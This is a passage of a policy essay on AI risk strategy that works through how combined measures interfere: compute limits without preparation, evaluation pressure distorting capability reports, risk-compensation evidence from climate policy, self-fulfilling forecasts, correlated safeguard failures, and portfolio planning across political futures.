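A government that cannot speed up vaccine trials or lawmaking can try to compensate by combining measures. Nearly every real strategy does this. Anthropic, for example, has delayed a training run, tries to foresee when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, and gives selected defenders early access. In the last section's small model, a forecast and a short delay together left less exposure than either did alone. But in practice, adding one measure can weaken the other in at least five ways, which the model left out.

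### Delay without preparation

The delay in that model came after the capability had appeared, when defenders were already at work. A limit on development also postpones the first appearance. Suppose again that a defence takes 12 months to build, and that the capability first appears 6 months from now and spreads 4 months later. Defenders who wait for the capability to appear start in month 6 and finish in month 18, but it spreads in month 10, so society is exposed for 8 months. If a compute cap delays the first appearance by 6 months, the spread and the defence both come 6 months later, and society is still exposed for 8 months.

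| When defenders start | Exposed months without the cap | Exposed months with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| When the capability appears | 8 | 8 |
| Today | 2 | 0 |

Defenders have reasons to wait. A hospital always has more urgent bills, and news of a slowdown makes it easier to put off spending on defenses. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. On cyber risks, the effort they could point to was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

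The government can fix this by funding the defence on the day the limit begins and setting dated targets. If it extends the limit whenever defenders are late, they have less reason to hurry, but if it never extends the limit, society may face an irreversible danger unprepared. The government could set a fixed end date for ordinary risks and allow extensions only where a failure would be permanent.

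### Restriction that removes evidence

Limits on release leave outsiders with fewer models to study, and penalties for alarming test results make the remaining evidence less trustworthy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the second problem from inside Anthropic. He thought the pause or slowdown required at the old policy's higher thresholds would hurt the company badly and do the public little good, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He led the rewrite of the policy, so he has a stake in showing that the old one was harmful.

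Even modest pressure can make a reassuring report nearly worthless. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Honest testers raise the alarm about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they raise no alarm, the chance of danger falls to about 9 per cent. Suppose instead that fear of a pause makes testers explain away most of their worrying results, and they raise the alarm about only 20 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. If these testers raise no alarm, the chance of danger falls only to about 26 per cent.

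Karnofsky proposes removing the penalty, because he expects companies to write more honest risk reports when an unwelcome conclusion does not automatically stop their work. He also found that publishing a report has some effect by itself. After Anthropic published its case for its third-level safeguards, staff who wanted to change those safeguards were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. But without the penalty, a company can also publish an alarming report and continue the work.

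Another fix is to base the limit on something that test results cannot change, such as a model's age. Westover, for example, proposes a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. A company would gain nothing by hiding a dangerous ability, because the wait would be the same either way. The drawback is that harmless models would have to wait just as long.

Restrictions can also keep knowledge from people who need it for defence. A security team, for example, often has to reproduce an attack before it can repair the flaw. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A rule about AI and hacking could make a similar distinction,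 or give verified defenders access to abilities that it withholds from the public.

### One stance as an excuse to neglect another

People who want to steer sometimes fear that talk of resilience will give politicians an excuse not to regulate AI. People have had the same argument about climate policy for decades, and researchers have tested it. The feared effect is risk compensation, in which people who feel protected do less to prevent the danger. The opposite effect is risk salience, in which hearing about protective measures reminds people of the danger and makes them more willing to prevent it.

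Most of the experiments give little support to the fear:

- Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, showed people a news article about an irrigation technology. It presented the technology as efficient, as a way to cut emissions, or as protection against drought. In the first experiment, political moderates who read the drought version were the most willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this, but neither experiment showed that discussing adaptation reduces support for prevention.
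- The Conversation's *Don’t be afraid to talk about the costs* describes an experiment in which 2,000 people read about a proposed petrol tax. Mentioning the costs of coping with climate change modestly increased support for the tax, especially when the article gave a figure of $500 a year in higher electricity bills. This is a weak test of the fear, because the article presented adaptation as an expense and not as a solution.
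- Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers, of whom 369 answered the main question. Support for a national policy to cut farm emissions was 54 per cent among farmers who saw no video, 66 per cent among those who saw one about preventing climate change, and 75 per cent among those who saw one about adapting to it. Only the difference between 54 and 75 per cent was statistically significant.

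The Norwegian result is encouraging, but the videos did not change what farmers did. Between 15 and 17 per cent of each group later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops, which both videos recommended. The adaptation video mostly strengthened the views of farmers who already favoured the policy. Byfuglien and colleagues think it worked partly by making farmers more concerned about local damage. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) warn that stressing nearby damage may instead push people towards adaptation and away from prevention, so the effect may depend on the audience.

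Surveys outside the laboratory fit the optimistic view. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) surveyed two European samples of 616 and 309 people and found that those willing to cut emissions were usually also willing to prepare for climate change. That is only a correlation, and people who worry about the climate would probably support both anyway.

People more readily neglect an expensive measure when they can choose a cheap one instead. When experimenters offered people a carbon tax or nothing, 70 per cent chose the tax. When people could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default, support for the tax fell to 55 per cent. Offering an unrelated measure on pensions had no such effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, support for the tax was 76 per cent when they considered it first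 and 59 per cent when they considered the default first.

The same experimenters also found that they could counter this effect by telling people how little the default would achieve. This raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 per cent and left the default as popular as before. Raimi (2022) likewise concludes that such effects are often small and that policymakers can avoid them.

The closest evidence on AI comes from three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, reports that people remained just as concerned about AI's present harms after reading dramatic warnings about its future. Talking about several dangers or stances therefore seems fairly safe. The carbon-tax result suggests more reason to worry about measures like the White House accord, which costs companies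 little and could make a binding law seem unnecessary. The accord's supporters could reduce that risk by stating plainly what it does not require.

One measure can also displace another because the same people have to do both. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's effort to stop thieves from copying its models drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the whole company more secure. Separate budgets and staff would help more than careful wording.

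### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can make the event it predicts happen sooner. Suppose forecasters persuade two rival companies that AI will automate research in 12 months and that the first company to automate it will stay ahead. Each had planned to spend 3 of those months on safety tests. If both drop the tests, automation arrives in 9 months, and the forecasters seem to have predicted too late a date. This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, in which planners who expect high demand for energy help to create it.

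A milder case occurred at Anthropic, whose leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross its higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, and this was one reason he wanted to drop the promise to pause. So the expectation of fast progress contributed to the removal of a rule that might have slowed it. The effect was probably small, since he did not believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own.

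A forecast can also prompt precautions that prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a major AI-assisted attack a 40 per cent chance within a year, and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. The government takes precautions that prevent three-quarters of such attacks, which reduces the two forecasts to 10 per cent and 1.25 per cent. If no attack happens, someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. People who forget the precautions will favour the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1, and after three such years by 4 to 1, when the evidence justifies only 1.3 to 1. They may then decide that the precautions are a waste of money.

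Forecasters can make this mistake less likely by publishing two probabilities, one with the precautions and one without. Governments can also count the attacks that defences stopped and compare organisations that took the precautions with similar ones that did not.

The dispute over whether AI development should have paused in 2023 is partly about how people respond to early warnings. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023), "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within a few years, and that even decades might not be enough to prepare. He now thinks that a global pause that year would have been worse than a later one, because alignment researchers would have lost valuable opportunities and the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen. Other critics point out that researchers would have had to test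 their ideas on models no more capable than GPT-4. If six months had passed without any sign of danger, voters might also have been less willing to pause again when it mattered more.

Supporters of an early pause reply that its main benefit would have been to make later pauses easier. Governments would have learned how to check compliance, and companies would have accepted that a halt was possible. They add that political opportunities pass, so a country that waits for the ideal moment may find that nobody is willing to act. The two sides disagree about whether a pause builds political support or uses it up, and neither view can be checked because there was no pause in 2023.

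In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the ability to slow down. This weakens the strongest version of the reply, because the chance to slow down had evidently not gone for good. But it also supports part of the reply, because three years earlier governments could have begun to build the tools the employees asked for. Building those tools early, as Carlsmith proposes, would not have required a pause in 2023 and would have made one easier in 2026.

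### Plans that rely on one another

Suppose a country has three safeguards, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. If any one of them is enough and they fail independently, the country has a 99.2 per cent chance of being protected. If each depends on the other two, so that all three must work, the chance falls to 51.2 per cent. A plan can appear to need only one of its safeguards when it actually needs all of them.

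A shared error does almost as much damage. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a surprise that defeats all three safeguards at once, the chance of failure rises from 0.8 per cent to 10.7 per cent. For AI, the most likely surprise of this kind is much faster progress than expected. Forecasters would then give less warning, better algorithms would weaken a limit on training compute, tests would become obsolete before researchers finished them, and defenders would have too little time to install repairs.

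Anthropic's old policy shows how a company's security plan can come to depend on somebody else's steering or on a favourable forecast. Staff preparing for the policy's fourth level of safeguards could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs, or improve security gradually and hope that they would not need the full standard soon. According to Karnofsky, that hope depended on either a pause backed by regulation or slow progress in AI.

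The new policy has a similar weakness, because it makes some of the strongest safeguards depend on what other developers do. Karnofsky also observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than something new. If other developers take the same position as Anthropic, companies will wait for one another and for regulation, while governments wait for the companies.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic already promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this promise, but it helps only after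 a rival has adopted such a safeguard.

Planners can look for the problem by listing what each measure assumes, then checking which measures would still work if a shared assumption proved false. At least one measure should still work. Backup power for hospitals, for example, is useful however fast AI advances and whether or not a treaty holds. A measure that depends on someone else needs a deadline, after which a fallback begins without further negotiation.

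### A temporary limit with work to do

Westover's proposal avoids several of these failures. The US government would restrict AI research immediately, and companies would use the time to secure themselves against foreign states and to do alignment work that adds little to capabilities. Researchers would also develop a science of risk assessment. Meanwhile, the government would seek an international ban that lasts until people know how to build powerful AI safely, or perhaps it would seek Plan A instead.

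The preparation starts with the limit, which does not depend on the test results that companies report. One version would cap a company's spending on research compute at 10 per cent of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. This would stay effective longer than a cap on the share of compute used for research, because the amount is fixed and would not rise as the company grew, although cheaper chips and better algorithms would still weaken it.

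The proposal depends on at least four things:

- American politicians have to act soon. Westover thinks the recent security failures and the Hugging Face incident are already sufficient evidence, but the White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord.
- The American lead has to last. Westover puts it at several months, but a six-month wait for new models would still be risky, since the best open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind at hacking.
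- Companies have to become much more secure. Karnofsky thinks that protection against the strongest state attackers is incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed. This supports slowing down, but it also means that a short limit might end before the work is done.
- Researchers must be able to learn enough from existing models. Karnofsky warns that some important dangers may appear only in highly advanced systems, and a science built on today's models could miss them.

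Westover would resort to Plan B, which includes sabotaging China's AI development, if an international ban did not work out. That at least gives the temporary limit a next step, but Chinese negotiators who learned that the United States was preparing sabotage would have less reason to trust its offer.

### A portfolio for different political futures

Other strategists doubt that any single plan can work when so much depends on politics. A treaty might be the best option if the United States and China are on good terms, but impossible if they are at war over Taiwan. A plan that needs both Congress and the president to agree is less likely to succeed when different parties control them, as they will from January 2027. These strategists therefore recommend a portfolio of measures. Some, such as requiring companies to be more open, would help in many futures. Others, such as methods for checking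 compliance with a pause, would be vital in a few futures and useless in the rest.

A measure that will probably go unused can still be worth preparing. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that the United States and China become willing to sign a treaty. If methods for verifying the treaty would then cut the risk to 5 per cent, preparing them reduces the overall risk by 3 percentage points. Defences that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 16 whatever happens reduce it by 4 points, so the verification methods are worth three-quarters as much as the defences.

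This calculation assumes enough money to finish both. If the country splits a budget that can pay for only one, it may end up with half a verification system, which would be useless when the talks begin. A portfolio therefore needs fewer projects than its supporters might like, and each has to be ready in time. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, projects that all take two years would all fail, however well they covered the political possibilities.

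Some options also rule out others. Plan A calls for publishing AI research, while Plan B depends on keeping an American lead. The United States could keep its research secret now and publish it later, but it could not take back what it had published. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favours keeping the research secret until a treaty is close, provided that companies can protect it from spies.

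The value of a portfolio also depends on whether partial measures add up. Karnofsky thinks they do, and looks for ways to reduce risk a little at a time. He rejects the view that the world must either adopt far better safety measures than anyone now plans or face almost certain disaster. People who hold that view should focus mostly on the few options that could prevent disaster outright, such as a treaty, and accept less protection against smaller harms.
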